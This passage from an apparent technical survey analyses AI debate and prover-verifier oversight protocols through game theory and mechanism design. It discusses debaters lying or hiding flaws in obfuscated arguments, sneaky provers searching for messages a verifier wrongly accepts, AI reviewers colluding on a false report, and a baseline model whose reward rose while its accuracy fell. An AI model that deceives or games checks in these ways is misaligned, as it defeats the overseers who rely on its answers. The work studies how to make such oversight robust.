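A developer who releases a fixed verifier makes it the leader, however it was trained, because new provers can then adapt to it. Anil and colleagues test for this by freezing the verifier and continuing to train the prover, and by using a strong optimizer to search directly for messages that the verifier accepts. A verifier trained only with a fully cooperative prover rejected none of the false claims, while the verifiers from the adversarial game rejected nearly all of them. This is good evidence that the adversarial incentive matters, but the tasks were tiny. For the task with the coloured plus sign, the researchers also reported the best of four runs, at the checkpoint that did best against optimized messages.

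These tests are only as strong as the attacker. Kirchner and colleagues' separate sneaky provers found no exploit in some verifiers within 8,000 training steps, but longer training might have found one.

In a zero-sum game, it is possible to limit the damage from a weak follower. Let g(v) be the payoff that verifier v truly guarantees, and m(v) the payoff it gets against the prover that training produced in response. If the prover always comes within η of its best response, m(v) is at most η above g(v). Choose the verifier v̂ with the highest measured payoff, and let v\* be the one with the best true guarantee. Then

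g(v̂) ≥ m(v̂) − η ≥ m(v\*) − η ≥ g(v\*) − η,

so the chosen verifier's guarantee is at most η worse than the best one. However, η has to hold for every verifier that training might consider. If some verifiers have flaws that are especially hard for a prover to find, they will get high measured payoffs, and the selection will favour them.

There is no such limit outside zero-sum games. In the checking-and-skimming game, a verifier that commits to checking 51% of proofs expects a careful prover and a payoff of 2.49. Being careful earns the prover only 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02 more than being sloppy, a difference that a half-trained prover could easily miss. If the prover stays sloppy, it loses only that 0.02, but the verifier's payoff falls by 2, to 0.49.

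*Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) proves that this kind of fragility is typical. The paper fixes the follower's payoffs and draws the leader's at random from a continuous distribution. With probability one, the leader's best commitment is unique, and if it involves randomizing, the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. This never happens in zero-sum games. The leader can reduce the risk by moving away from the point where the follower is indifferent. For example, a verifier that checks 75% of proofs gives up about a quarter of a point, but the prover then gains 0.5 by being careful, which is a much easier difference to learn from.

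A weak prover can also do harm on true claims, where it is supposed to help. If its early messages are uninformative, the verifier may learn to ignore them, and the pair can settle into the equilibrium where the prover sends blanks and the verifier tosses a coin. To make this less likely, Anil and colleagues first trained the prover to solve the problems itself, so that its first messages would be informative. This sped up training considerably in the plus-sign task, but pretraining the prover to convergence made the results worse.

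## Two recursive debate protocols with different guarantees

Obfuscated arguments succeed because the original recursive debate requires Bob to point to the false step. Two newer protocols drop this requirement. In *prover-estimator debate*, he only has to say how likely each step is to be true. In *fractional block sensitivity debate*, he picks a step at random, with odds that depend on how the steps fit together. Both protocols suit arguments whose conclusion survives small mistakes in the steps, but their guarantees differ. Prover-estimator debate has a Stackelberg guarantee that holds on average over many questions, while fractional block sensitivity debate gives each side a fixed honest strategy that works on every question.

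### Prover-estimator debate, step by step

Suppose Alice has done a statistical study and claims that one of its modelling assumptions is sound. In an example from Li and colleagues, people would accept the assumption if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Say there are 99 papers. Alice's claim then splits into 99 subclaims, one for each paper. Each of these splits further, until the pieces are small enough for a person to judge. In the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a debate follows one path down such a tree:

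1. Alice answers the main question, yes or no. Bob states the probability that the true answer is yes. A random draw at Bob's odds then produces a yes or a no, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim. His probabilities may depend on one another, so he can say, for example, that two papers based on the same data stand or fall together.
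4. Another random draw turns Bob's probabilities into a set of answers, and an agreed rule, here a majority vote, combines them into an answer to the claim. If Alice named the right direction, she gains the difference between this result and Bob's earlier probability. If she named the wrong one, she loses the difference, and if she said "about right", nothing changes hands.
5. Alice picks the subclaim on which she thinks Bob is furthest off. It becomes the claim for the next round, where the stakes are higher. In the last round a person answers the claim, and this answer takes the place of the random draw.

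Bob loses whatever Alice gains, so the game is zero-sum. Suppose he gives the main claim a 30% probability, but his probabilities for the papers imply a 90% chance that most of them support it. If Alice said that 30% was too low, she gains on average 0.6 times the stakes of the round. To avoid this loss, Bob has to reflect his doubts about the main claim in his probabilities for the subclaims, and do the same each time a subclaim is split further.

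An obfuscated argument no longer helps a dishonest Alice. Suppose she splits a false claim into ten subclaims that must all hold, and exactly one of them is false, but neither player knows which. Bob gives the main claim a probability of zero. He then says that exactly one subclaim is false and each is equally likely to be the false one, so each has a 90% chance of being true. His probabilities are consistent with one another, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison. She can pick a subclaim and say that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten she is right and gains 0.1, and one time out of ten she is wrong and loses 0.9, which averages to zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero. She could gain only by knowing more than Bob about where the flaw is.

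### What an honest Alice can secure

Conversely, when Alice is honest, Bob might deny a true claim and spread his error so thinly over the subclaims that no single probability looks wrong. The protocol therefore needs arguments that limit how thinly he can spread it.

This limit is the *stability* of the argument, written ρ. If each of Bob's subclaim probabilities is within δ of the truth, the probability they imply for the conclusion must be within ρδ of the truth. So if Bob's probabilities are consistent and he is off by e on the conclusion, he must be off by at least e/ρ on some subclaim, which helps an honest Alice more when ρ is small.

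When ρ = 4, Bob can shrink his error by a factor of 4 each time a claim splits. If he gives a true claim a probability of zero, his error starts at 1. In a tree where claims split d = 5 times, he can reduce it to 1/4 after the first split, 1/16 after the second, and 1/1,024 by the time a person answers the last claim.

Bob can also make an honest Alice lose some rounds. If he assigns a true claim a probability of 50%, she says this is too low. He can then assign the subclaims such low probabilities that they imply a probability of zero for the original claim, and Alice loses 0.5 even though she was right. But this leaves Bob with larger errors in the next round, where higher stakes let Alice win back her loss.

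A short calculation shows that it is enough for the stakes to grow by a factor of ρ each round. Write e_k for Bob's error on the current claim when k splits remain, and let the stakes in that round be 1/ρ^k. Alice names the true direction of Bob's error and always picks the subclaim on which he is furthest off. Her average gain in the round is then at least

(e_k − ρe_(k−1))/ρ^k = e_k/ρ^k − e_(k−1)/ρ^(k−1).

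When we add up the rounds, every term cancels except the first, e_d/ρ^d, and the last, −e_0, which the final round offsets. If the opening reward is worth 1/ρ^(d+1), Alice also gets (1 − e_d)/ρ^(d+1) from it on average. Her total is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), or 1/4,096 in the example, however Bob plays.

This is the completeness half of the guarantee. A single honest strategy for Alice works against every Bob, even one with unlimited computing power. But Alice must know the right answer to every subclaim that could come up, a condition called *provability*, and must find at least one stable way to split the claim.

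### The error in the first version

The main theorem in the 2025 version of the paper was wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and they co-wrote the revised version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in July 2026. The revision defines stability by limiting changes in the *marginal*, or overall, probabilities of subclaims, whereas the 2025 version limited changes in their *conditional* probabilities, meaning the probability of each one given the answers to those before it.

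Bob's error on the conclusion can be larger than his error on any one paper when his errors are correlated. Suppose all 99 papers support Alice, but Bob gives each a 10% chance of not supporting her. If he treats the papers as independent, he should be almost certain that a majority supports her. But he could instead assign a 19.8% chance to 50 randomly chosen papers failing together. Each paper still has a 10% chance of failing, since 0.198 × 50/99 = 0.1, but Bob's error on the conclusion is now 19.8%, almost twice his error on any one paper.

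The original definition did not cover this Bob. Once one paper in the draw has failed, he gives the next one only a 50% chance, which is too far from the truth to count as a small conditional error. His errors are small under the new definition because it uses each paper's overall 10%.

The change limits how far independent evidence can help. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) summarizes the first version and reports a proof that enough independent evidence always makes a stable argument possible, through repeated majority votes. Under the original definition, such votes could make errors shrink on the way up the tree. Under the new one, ρ is never below 1 for a conclusion that could be overturned, because Bob can assign a small probability to all the necessary subclaims being false at once. Even a unanimous vote of 99 papers has a ρ of about 2, so errors can still double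 at every level. That is still far better than an argument with 99 steps that must all be right, where ρ is 99.

### Which arguments are stable

If an argument isn't stable, an honest Alice may lose, but a dishonest Alice gains nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. The drawback is that judges would have to do without many correct arguments.

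Beth Barnes, who had described obfuscated arguments in 2020, praised the technical work in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, but she didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscation is a problem for recursive methods. She had always seen the difficulty as one of completeness, since a judge can avoid false conclusions by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She thought the protocol didn't solve her original examples. She also pointed out that the first version of the stability condition ruled out any argument where errors accumulate, such as a proof in which every step must be right.

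The new definition allows such a proof, but the honest payoff shrinks with each split. If ten steps must all hold, ρ is 10, and after five splits the payoff is one in a million. At that point, the debate is no more efficient than checking the whole tree.

How often stable arguments exist in practice is an empirical question. Barnes thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence. Jacob Pfau suggested testing debaters on questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where the debaters can see the proof but the judge can't. The debaters would have to argue from their sense of what makes a proof natural, and Pfau found it unclear what would count as independent evidence there.

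Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, asked what would happen if people systematically judged claims by their tone. Alice writes the subclaims, so she could word them to make the human answers contradict one another. Bob would then lose either for disagreeing with the judge or for being inconsistent. Irving replied that such a bias can break the scheme even before training is considered, and that fixing this would require a protocol designed to withstand certain kinds of systematic error.

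### A Bob for each Alice

The soundness half of the theorem works the other way round. For each strategy of Alice's there is some Bob who limits her average payoff to

(her share of correct answers)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a tolerance that Bob can make smaller by using more computing power. An Alice who is always wrong gets at most η.

The proof constructs this Bob in stages. He starts by treating every combination of answers as equally likely. The proof then looks for a test, built from Alice's strategy, that can tell Bob's randomly drawn answers from the true ones by more than a small margin, on average over the questions. For example, Alice might tend to pick a kind of subclaim to which Bob assigns 70% probability but which is true only half the time. If such a test exists, Bob adjusts his probabilities to remove the discrepancy, and the search repeats. These adjustments are a form of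 online gradient descent, and a standard result limits how many he can need. The search ends when no such test remains. Alice's choices of a subclaim and a direction are themselves tests of this kind, so they earn her almost nothing beyond the opening reward.

Alice has to be fixed first because Bob consists of corrections to that particular Alice, so an Alice who looked for different patterns would need a different Bob. The minimax theorem doesn't simply supply a single Bob for every Alice, because a Bob who had to run every Alice in a large mixture could be enormous.

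No one could carry out this construction, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, because each correction uses the true answers, which would take exponential computing power to find. The construction proves that a small enough Bob exists, but training would have to find him in some other way.

The paper describes Bob's computing effort as comparable to Alice's, but the bound on his size grows in proportion to both 1/η² and 2^(2q), where q is the number of subclaims per split. With η at 2.4 millionths, a value the equilibrium theorem makes relevant, 1/η² is about 170 billion. Ten subclaims multiply the bound by about a million more, and with 99 papers it is too large to be useful. These are upper bounds from a proof, and a trained network might need far less, but they don't show that a Bob of Alice's size would be good enough.

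Bob also has to know what Alice knows. In the proof, he can consult her strategy at every step of his computation. Irving explained in the online discussion that this represents two copies of the same model, or two similar models, and that a stronger Alice would probably find arguments Bob can't defend against.

### Within 2.4 millionths of equilibrium

Completeness and soundness together give a theorem that Alice answers almost all questions correctly in every equilibrium where she leads, Bob follows, and both play close to optimally. With ρ = 4, d = 5 and an error parameter of ε = 0.01, the theorem guarantees that over 95% of her answers are correct.

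"Close" here means within ε/ρ^(d+1) of the best available payoff. In the example this is

0.01/4⁶ = 0.01/4,096 ≈ 0.0000024,

or about 2.4 millionths, in a game where the last round alone can bring a gain or loss of up to 1. The tolerance has to be this small because honesty is worth so little. An Alice who is always right can count on 1/4,096, and one who is always wrong can be held to almost nothing. Each percentage point of wrong answers therefore costs her about 2.4 millionths.

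Provability and stability may also each fail on at most ε/ρ^(d+1) of the questions, or one question in about 410,000. This is a very demanding requirement for arguments about published papers. Lowering ρ from 4 to 2 would raise the limit for five splits to 0.01/64, or one question in 6,400. At ρ = 4, each further split divides the limit by four.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that developers can train the debaters with "standard methods that converge to Stackelberg equilibria in zero-sum games". The best-known such method is gradient descent-ascent, which repeatedly moves Alice's weights in the direction that raises her payoff and Bob's in the direction that lowers it. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), this method reaches a Stackelberg equilibrium quickly if the payoff is strongly concave in the leader's parameters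 and strongly convex in the follower's, which means roughly that each player faces a smooth landscape with a single best point. Without these shapes, convergence is guaranteed only if training starts near an equilibrium and the landscape around it is favourable.

The payoff of a debate between language models has no such simple shape as a function of their weights, so at best the local guarantee applies. Training may therefore end at an equilibrium that is only local, but the theorem about correct answers requires a global one. This makes the claim that standard methods suffice much stronger than the convergence results behind it. The training attempt in *When Debate Fails* did not end at the honest equilibrium.

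The paper also says that developers can tell from Alice's average payoff whether training has succeeded, because it will fall below a known threshold if she can't find stable arguments that she knows to be right. Part of this is correct whatever Bob does. Where provability and stability hold, honest play earns at least 1/4,096 against any Bob, so a lower average proves that Alice isn't playing honestly and well.

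A payoff above the threshold is harder to interpret, because the soundness theorem guarantees only that some Bob could keep a dishonest Alice's payoff low, and the Bob in training may not be that one. Against a poor estimator, Alice could lie and earn hundreds of times 1/4,096, so an average well above the threshold would be a warning, as in the answerer-critic game. In the single-player baseline that Kenton and colleagues compared with debate, the model's reward kept rising while the accuracy of its answers fell. Alice's payoff is informative only alongside separate evidence that Bob is playing close to his best.

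The payoff would also be hard to measure. If just one debate in a hundred ended with a gain or loss of about 1 in the last round, the standard deviation would be about 0.1. It would then take around 1.7 billion debates to bring the standard error of the average payoff down to 2.4 millionths. If both players were already honest, Alice's payoff would hardly vary and a few thousand debates might be enough, but the purpose of the measurement is to find out whether they are honest.

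### Checking a subclaim at random

The three researchers who corrected the theorem have also published a second protocol with Brown-Cohen. In this protocol, by Li and colleagues, Alice again splits a claim into subclaims, but she also states an answer to each. If these answers don't imply her answer to the claim, she loses at once. Bob then checks how sensitive her argument is to mistakes, and she also loses at once if it is too sensitive. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, and the debate continues there. At the bottom of the tree, a person answers the remaining subclaim, and Alice wins if she gave the same answer.

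The sensitivity check uses *sensitive blocks*. A sensitive block is a set of Alice's answers that would change the conclusion if someone reversed all of them. Bob assigns a weight t_i to each subclaim i by solving a linear program:

minimize t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q, with every t_i ≥ 0 and a total weight of at least 1 in every sensitive block.

The smallest possible total is the *fractional block sensitivity* of the argument. It equals ρ in the corrected definition of stability, so the two protocols handle the same arguments. If the total exceeds the protocol's limit, Alice loses. Otherwise Bob picks each subclaim with probability t_i divided by the total.

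Suppose Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers support her. If a majority doesn't, then at least 17 of those 66 answers must be false, because 66 − 17 = 49. Any set of reversals that overturns the vote must include at least 17 of the 66, so Bob can give each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 and the other papers no weight, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. He picks one of the 66 at random and has at least a 17 in 66 chance, slightly more than a quarter, of picking a false one. As the number of papers grows, with two thirds in favour, the total approaches 4.

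| Rule | Alice's answers | False answers needed to support a false conclusion | ρ | Bob's chance of picking a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 99 | 99 yes | 50 | 1.98 | 50.5% |
| Majority of 99 | 66 yes | 17 | 3.88 | 25.8% |
| Majority of 99 | 50 yes | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| All of 10 | 10 yes | 1 | 10 | 10% |

With a limit of 4, Alice needs at least 66 papers in her favour. If she has only 50, she loses even if she is right about all of them. If her argument requires every subclaim to hold (a logical AND), she can split a claim into at most four parts. Li and colleagues think this restriction is natural, because people should distrust an argument that depends on fuzzy judgments and would fail if a single one were wrong.

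Bob works out his odds from the rule and Alice's stated answers, without needing to know which subclaims are false or even whether the main claim is false. In the 2018 protocol, he had to find the false half every time. Someone still has to check that the split itself is legitimate, for instance that Alice hasn't left out the papers that contradict her. The model assumes that people can check this easily and that a debater who proposes an invalid split loses immediately.

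### How often Bob catches a lie

To see why Bob catches lies, suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is false, but her answers to the subclaims imply it. Some of those answers must be false, since correct ones would imply the correct conclusion. Reversing all the false ones changes the conclusion, so they form a sensitive block, and their weights sum to at least 1. The weights of all the subclaims sum to at most ρ, so Bob picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. Alice then has to defend a false claim at the next level, where the same reasoning applies. After d splits, the person at the bottom of the tree sees a false answer, and Alice loses, with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

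For ρ = 4 and d = 5 this is 1/4⁵, or one debate in 1,024. An honest Alice never loses, so a single loss shows that she lied. The probability that a lying Alice wins n debates in a row is at most (1 − 1/1,024)^n, which drops below 1% at n = 4,714. A person answers one small question per debate, so about 4,700 judgments are enough to catch a lie 99% of the time. By comparison, if every claim splits into 99 subclaims, five splits produce about 9.5 billion questions at the bottom of the tree.

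This calculation, like the theorem, assumes a judge who never errs. If the person at the bottom answers one question in 1,000 wrong, an honest Alice has less than a 1% chance of surviving all 4,714 debates. Counting her losses instead of stopping at the first one wouldn't easily solve the problem, because her loss rate of one in 1,000 would be about the same as the one in 1,024 that the theorem guarantees for a liar. To use the protocol with real people, developers would need several opinions on each question or a much lower ρ.

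Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions. This holds even for a checker that combines the judge with an honest Bob, sees the whole tree in advance, and can talk to Alice without limit. Suppose that every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and that no two questions at the bottom are the same. Then for any checker that asks m questions, there is a second set of human judgments that reverses the correct conclusion but changes the checker's chance of accepting by at most m/ρ^d. To be right with probability 0.99 under both sets, the checker must ask at least 0.98ρ^d questions, which is 1,004 in the example.

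The reason is a game of hide-and-seek inside the linear program. Alice hides her false answers in a sensitive block, and Bob searches one subclaim. If Bob chooses the subclaim with the right probabilities, he can find a false answer with probability 1/ρ. Alice can draw the block from a distribution that prevents any searcher from doing better. In the 66-paper case, she picks the 17 false answers at random. If she does this at every level, the probabilities multiply, so a checker who can ask only a few questions will usually miss every judgment that matters.

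The count of questions includes any that Bob answers himself by consulting a learned model of human judgment, so a protocol that avoids the bound would have to use something other than answers to questions. Li and colleagues suggest that a protocol might exploit Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, or Alice's limited computing power, but they leave this open.

### Is honesty dominant?

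Li and colleagues call honest play a dominant strategy for both players, meaning a best response to everything the opponent could do.

If the true answer has a suitable decomposition, honesty is a weakly dominant strategy for Alice. She wins with certainty by being honest, and no strategy can do better, though lying can do equally well against a Bob who always looks in the wrong place.

In a single debate, Bob's prescribed sampling isn't always a best response to Alice's strategy. Suppose Alice habitually lies about the same 17 papers and hides her lies in equally predictable places further down. If Bob knows her habits, he can follow the lies to the bottom and win every time, while the prescribed sampling may win only one debate in 1,024. The sampling does guarantee him a chance of winning, and that chance is the highest he can secure without knowing where she lies.

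Repeating the debate narrows the difference. Suppose 4,714 debates count as one game, and Bob wins if he catches Alice lying at least once. If he samples as prescribed, he wins at least 99% of the time, however Alice lies. No other strategy can improve on this by more than one percentage point, so sampling is nearly dominant. Doubling the number of debates would reduce that margin to a hundredth of a percentage point.

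This difference would affect what Bob learns in training. If he is rewarded after each debate, he will learn to check the places where Alice currently lies instead of sampling at random. He will catch more lies for a while, but may catch none once Alice changes her habits. If he is rewarded only after a long series of debates, he gains little by departing from the prescribed probabilities, but each reward requires thousands of human judgments.

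A developer could also avoid training Bob. His odds depend only on the agreed rule and Alice's stated answers, so an ordinary program can compute them when the rule is explicit. This is trivial for a majority vote, but a complicated rule with many subclaims can have an exponential number of sensitive blocks. Alice would then train against a fixed opponent, which would lend some support to Li and colleagues' claim that dominant strategies make training more stable. They cite no experiment for that claim. Honesty would still earn only slightly more reward than lying, because in the example an honest Alice wins every debate against the prescribed sampling, while a liar who hides well wins 1,023 out of 1,024.

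## One honest equilibrium or only honest equilibria: partial and full implementation

Both recursive protocols are meant to get true answers from players who care only about their scores. Economists call the general problem *mechanism design*. A planner wants an outcome that depends on facts only the players know. The planner can't make the players honest but can choose the rules of the game. Economists study which outcomes the planner can bring about this way. In an oversight protocol, the developer is the planner, the debaters are the players, and the right answer is the fact the developer doesn't know.

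Suppose a developer asks two AI reviewers whether a program has a bug, and both know the answer. If their reports match, the developer accepts the report and gives each reviewer a reward of 1. If the reports differ, neither gets anything. Telling the truth is an equilibrium, because a reviewer who lies while the other is honest loses the reward. But it is also an equilibrium for both to say "no bug" whether or not there is one.

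Let θ be the state of the world (here "bug" or "no bug") and f(θ) the outcome the planner wants in that state. A *mechanism* is a set of rules that turns the players' messages into an outcome. It *partially implements* f if, in every state, some equilibrium leads to f(θ). It *fully implements* f if, in every state, at least one equilibrium exists and every equilibrium leads to f(θ). *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality* (Maskin, 1999) uses this definition of full implementation. The reviewers' game implements the truth partially but not fully.

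### Preferences that reveal the facts

A planner can sometimes learn the facts because the players want different things in different states. Maskin (2007), in *Mechanism Design*, imagines an energy authority that has to choose one fuel for two consumers; call them Carol and Dan. In state 1 they care mostly about the present, and in state 2 mostly about the future. They know which state they are in, but the authority doesn't. Their rankings, from best to worst, are:

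| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Carol | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | nuclear, gas, coal, oil |
| Dan | nuclear, oil, coal, gas | oil, gas, coal, nuclear |

The authority wants oil in state 1 and gas in state 2, since each is then the second choice of both consumers. Asking them which state it is doesn't work. Carol prefers gas to oil in both states, so she always says "state 2", and Dan prefers oil to gas in both, so he always says "state 1". The authority can instead let Carol choose a row and Dan a column:

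| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | oil | coal |
| Bottom | nuclear | gas |

In state 1, Dan prefers Left whatever Carol does. Carol then prefers Top, and they get oil. In state 2, Carol prefers Bottom whatever Dan does. Dan then prefers Right, and they get gas. Each state has exactly one equilibrium, and it leads to the fuel the authority wants, although neither consumer cares what the authority wants.

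This works only because the rankings change in the right way between the states. Maskin's condition for this is *monotonicity*. Write u_i(a, θ) for how much player i likes outcome a in state θ, and suppose the planner wants a in state θ. If, for every player i and every outcome b,

u_i(a, θ) ≥ u_i(b, θ) implies u_i(a, θ′) ≥ u_i(b, θ′),

then the planner must also want a in state θ′. In other words, if a doesn't fall behind any alternative in anyone's ranking, it has to remain the planner's choice.

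Maskin proved that no mechanism can fully implement a rule in Nash equilibrium if the rule lacks this property. Suppose an equilibrium leads to a in state θ. If a player could gain by switching strategies in state θ′, the switch would lead to some b that the player prefers to a in θ′. Since a hasn't fallen behind b, the player already preferred b in θ and would have switched there too, which contradicts the equilibrium in θ. So the same strategies are still an equilibrium in θ′, and they still lead to a.

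In another of Maskin's examples, the authority wants oil in state 1 and nuclear power in state 2. The states differ only in Carol's ranking, where nuclear power moves ahead of coal in state 2. Oil doesn't fall in either person's ranking, so no mechanism can give the authority what it wants in both states.

With three or more players, monotonicity is also sufficient if the rule satisfies a mild extra condition, *no veto power*, which requires the planner to want any outcome that all the players, or all but one, rank first. With only two players, as in most debates, it can be hard to tell from conflicting messages which player departed from the equilibrium, and therefore which to punish.

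### Debaters want to win whatever is true

Alice and Bob each want to win the debate as much when their answer is wrong as when it is right. So when the truth changes, no outcome falls in either debater's ranking, and monotonicity requires the planner to want the same outcome as before. The only answer rules that satisfy monotonicity are therefore constant ones, such as always answering "no".

Ben-Porath and Lipman (2012), in *Implementation with partial provability*, describe a lawsuit with the same structure. The judge wants damages to equal the harm done, but the plaintiff always wants more and the defendant always wants less. Their argument that no mechanism can achieve the judge's goal without evidence is even simpler than Maskin's. If the players' preferences and available messages are the same in two states, any mechanism produces the same game in both. The equilibria are then also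 the same, under any equilibrium concept, so the outcomes can't track the state.

The reviewers' rewards depend only on their reports, so if both reporting "no bug" is an equilibrium when the report is true, it is also an equilibrium when the report is false. By changing these rewards, a developer could remove the equilibrium in both cases or keep it in both, but could not keep it only when the report is true. Making the game zero-sum wouldn't help, because a zero-sum game has a single value. If the game is the same with or without a bug, Alice is as likely to win in equilibrium when she is wrong as when she is right.

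### Arguments that only a true claim has

Debate can still work because the truth can affect which arguments the debaters are able to make, or how the judge's checks turn out. Kartik and Tercieux (2012), in *Implementation with evidence*, show that rules without Maskin's monotonicity can be implemented when players can submit evidence, meaning messages that are harder to send in some states than in others, or impossible to send in some states.

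In Ben-Porath and Lipman's example, a person who can play the piano can prove it by playing a piece. Someone who can't play can only make noise, but a pianist could do that too, so nobody can prove that they *can't* play. A judge can still tell the two cases apart, because proof is possible in only one of them. But if every player has the same evidence available in two states, the judge has to treat those states alike. Ben-Porath and Lipman call this condition *measurability* and prove that it is necessary whenever the players' preferences don't depend on the state.

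In the game with proofs and blanks, the prover can attach a proof only to a true claim. In most debates, the debaters can say anything, so the judge has to tell true claims from false ones by checking them. Alice could say that 49 is prime, but the judge found that it is 7 × 7.

The threat of a single check can be enough to deter false statements throughout a debate. In Kovařík and Carey's model, the judge can verify any fact about the world, but only one per debate. If a debater misstates a fact, the opponent can point to the lie and the judge can check it. Kovařík and Carey therefore assume that debaters make only true statements about individual facts, so the judge can treat those statements as evidence.

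Measurability also limits what debate can settle. In the earlier example of an AI agent that builds a paper around a surprising statistic, readers would want to know whether the agent chose the statistic before or after seeing the results. If no log exists and the data would look the same either way, the debaters can make the same arguments and the judge's checks give the same results in both cases. No debate protocol can then recover the answer, even if both debaters know it.

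It also matters who has the evidence. Suppose that only Bob has a document proving Alice right. If he says nothing, the judge sees exactly what the judge would see if Bob were right and no such document existed, so the judge can't punish his silence without also punishing him when he is right. Bob therefore keeps quiet and wins. Kartik and Tercieux show that, in general, a player has no reason to disprove a false claim that already gives them their best possible outcome. The problem is less common in debate between two copies of the same model, because they share most of what they know, but the copy that did the work may be the only one that saw what happened.

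Rewards beyond winning and losing can solve this. Ben-Porath and Lipman prove that if the players have a limited stake in the outcome, a planner who can add fines and payments can fully implement any rule that satisfies measurability, even with two players. Their mechanism has several stages and uses challenges. Developers can use this approach because they choose the rewards in training. The result holds even if players can forge evidence, provided that forging it lowers their payoff. But inventing a document doesn't lower a language model's payoff unless someone checks it, so the checks remain essential.

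Kartik and Tercieux find a more surprising way out in a slight preference for honesty, which makes a player a little worse off for misreporting the state. Suppose there are at least three players and, whatever the outcome, at least two of them would prefer something else. The planner can then implement any rule as long as at least one player in each state has this preference for honesty, even if the planner doesn't know which player it is.

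Developers would need only one of several models to have a slight preference for honesty, but copies of one model probably all have that preference or all lack it, and training that rewards only winning does nothing to preserve it. A debate with one winner and one loser also fails the condition about dissatisfied players, because only the loser wants a different outcome.

### Which theorems cover every equilibrium

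Evidence makes full implementation possible, but only if the rules use it. In prover-verifier games, Anil and colleagues get only partial implementation when both players choose at once, because the verifier may ignore the prover. When the verifier commits first, they get full implementation, and so do Kirchner and colleagues. In mechanism design terms, a verifier that is still learning is another player, and it becomes part of the rules once it commits.

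The verifier-first theorems hold for "every" equilibrium partly because fewer equilibria qualify. Anil and colleagues note that all verifier-first equilibria in their game are also Nash equilibria. The game still has bad Nash equilibria, which the theorem excludes only because a verifier able to commit would avoid them. If training doesn't give the verifier that ability, the bad equilibria matter again. Kartik and Tercieux mention a similar tradeoff in economics. Planners can implement more rules if they count only some Nash equilibria as plausible, but critics have found that such results can fail when players are even slightly unsure of the state.

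Zero-sum debates don't need this restriction. All equilibria of a zero-sum game give the same payoffs, so if Alice's payoff is her chance of winning and one equilibrium always produces the right verdict, they all do. The 2018 theorem is stated in terms of optimal play, but it guarantees a win for the debater on the correct side, so the verdict is right in every Nash equilibrium. By the same reasoning, every Nash equilibrium of doubly-efficient debate gives the right verdict at least 60% of the time.

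In fractional block sensitivity debate, Alice also chooses her own answer. If a suitable decomposition exists, she always wins by playing honestly and sometimes loses if she gives a wrong answer, so no exact Nash equilibrium contains a wrong answer.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' equilibrium theorem for prover-estimator debate covers every approximate equilibrium in which Alice leads. Their introduction to the theorem suggests a weaker, partial result, because they describe it as showing that correct answers are an equilibrium.

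| Protocol | Equilibria covered | What holds in them |
|---|---|---|
| Prover-verifier game, simultaneous choice | At least one Nash equilibrium | The verifier is complete and sound |
| Prover-verifier game, verifier first | Every Stackelberg equilibrium | The verifier is complete and sound |
| Fact-revealing debate with enough arguments | Every Nash equilibrium | The answer is true |
| Debate with unlimited computing power | Every Nash equilibrium | The verdict is right |
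| Doubly-efficient debate | Every Nash equilibrium | The verdict is right at least 60% of the time |
| Fractional block sensitivity debate | Every exact Nash equilibrium | The answer is right |
| Prover-estimator debate | Every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice leading | Over 95% of answers are right, for an error parameter of 0.01 |

Each row holds only under its theorem's assumptions, and most of the theorems assume a judge that makes no mistakes or only limited ones. Alignment researchers have disagreed about how much of these guarantees still holds when the judge is easier to fool.

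### When every argument has a rebuttal

In the essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski tries to justify debate when either side can mislead the judge. Demski assumes that every bad argument has a *defeater*, an explanation that shows the judge what is wrong with it, and that every bad defeater has its own defeater. Two players take turns, and the judge rates each statement as though nobody will answer it. A player scores 1 for a statement that seems to defeat the previous one, and the opponent then loses 2. Conceding scores 0. The debate has some chance of ending after each turn.

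The larger penalty is meant to stop liars from fighting on. Suppose a player's only possible reply is a lie that the judge will accept at first. The debate ends immediately afterwards with probability p, and otherwise the opponent exposes the lie. If the penalty were 1, the lie would earn

1 − (1 − p) = p

on average, so it would always be better than conceding. With a penalty of 2, it earns

1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1,

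which is negative as long as p is below one half. The player then does better to concede, and mutual honesty is an equilibrium.

Demski recognised that the honest equilibrium might not be the only one. For any argument, even an honest one, there might be some reply that the judge would find convincing. A player who notices a lie can then gain one point by exposing it, but would lose two if the judge accepted a dishonest comeback. Leaving aside the chance that the debate ends first, speaking up gains points on average only if the judge would accept such comebacks less than half as often as honest objections. Otherwise the player does better to keep quiet, and the lie goes unchallenged.

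Rohin Shah argued in the comments that changing the scores couldn't fix this. Honest arguments stand out in Demski's game because, at least sometimes, nobody can find a convincing reply to them. If every honest argument has a convincing dishonest reply, then in the worst case no scoring rule makes honesty the only equilibrium.

This is measurability in another form. The truth can affect the scores only through the judge's reactions. If every statement has an equally convincing reply whatever the truth is, the game and its equilibria are the same in every state. Demski agreed that, for sufficiently capable players, nothing would distinguish an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one.

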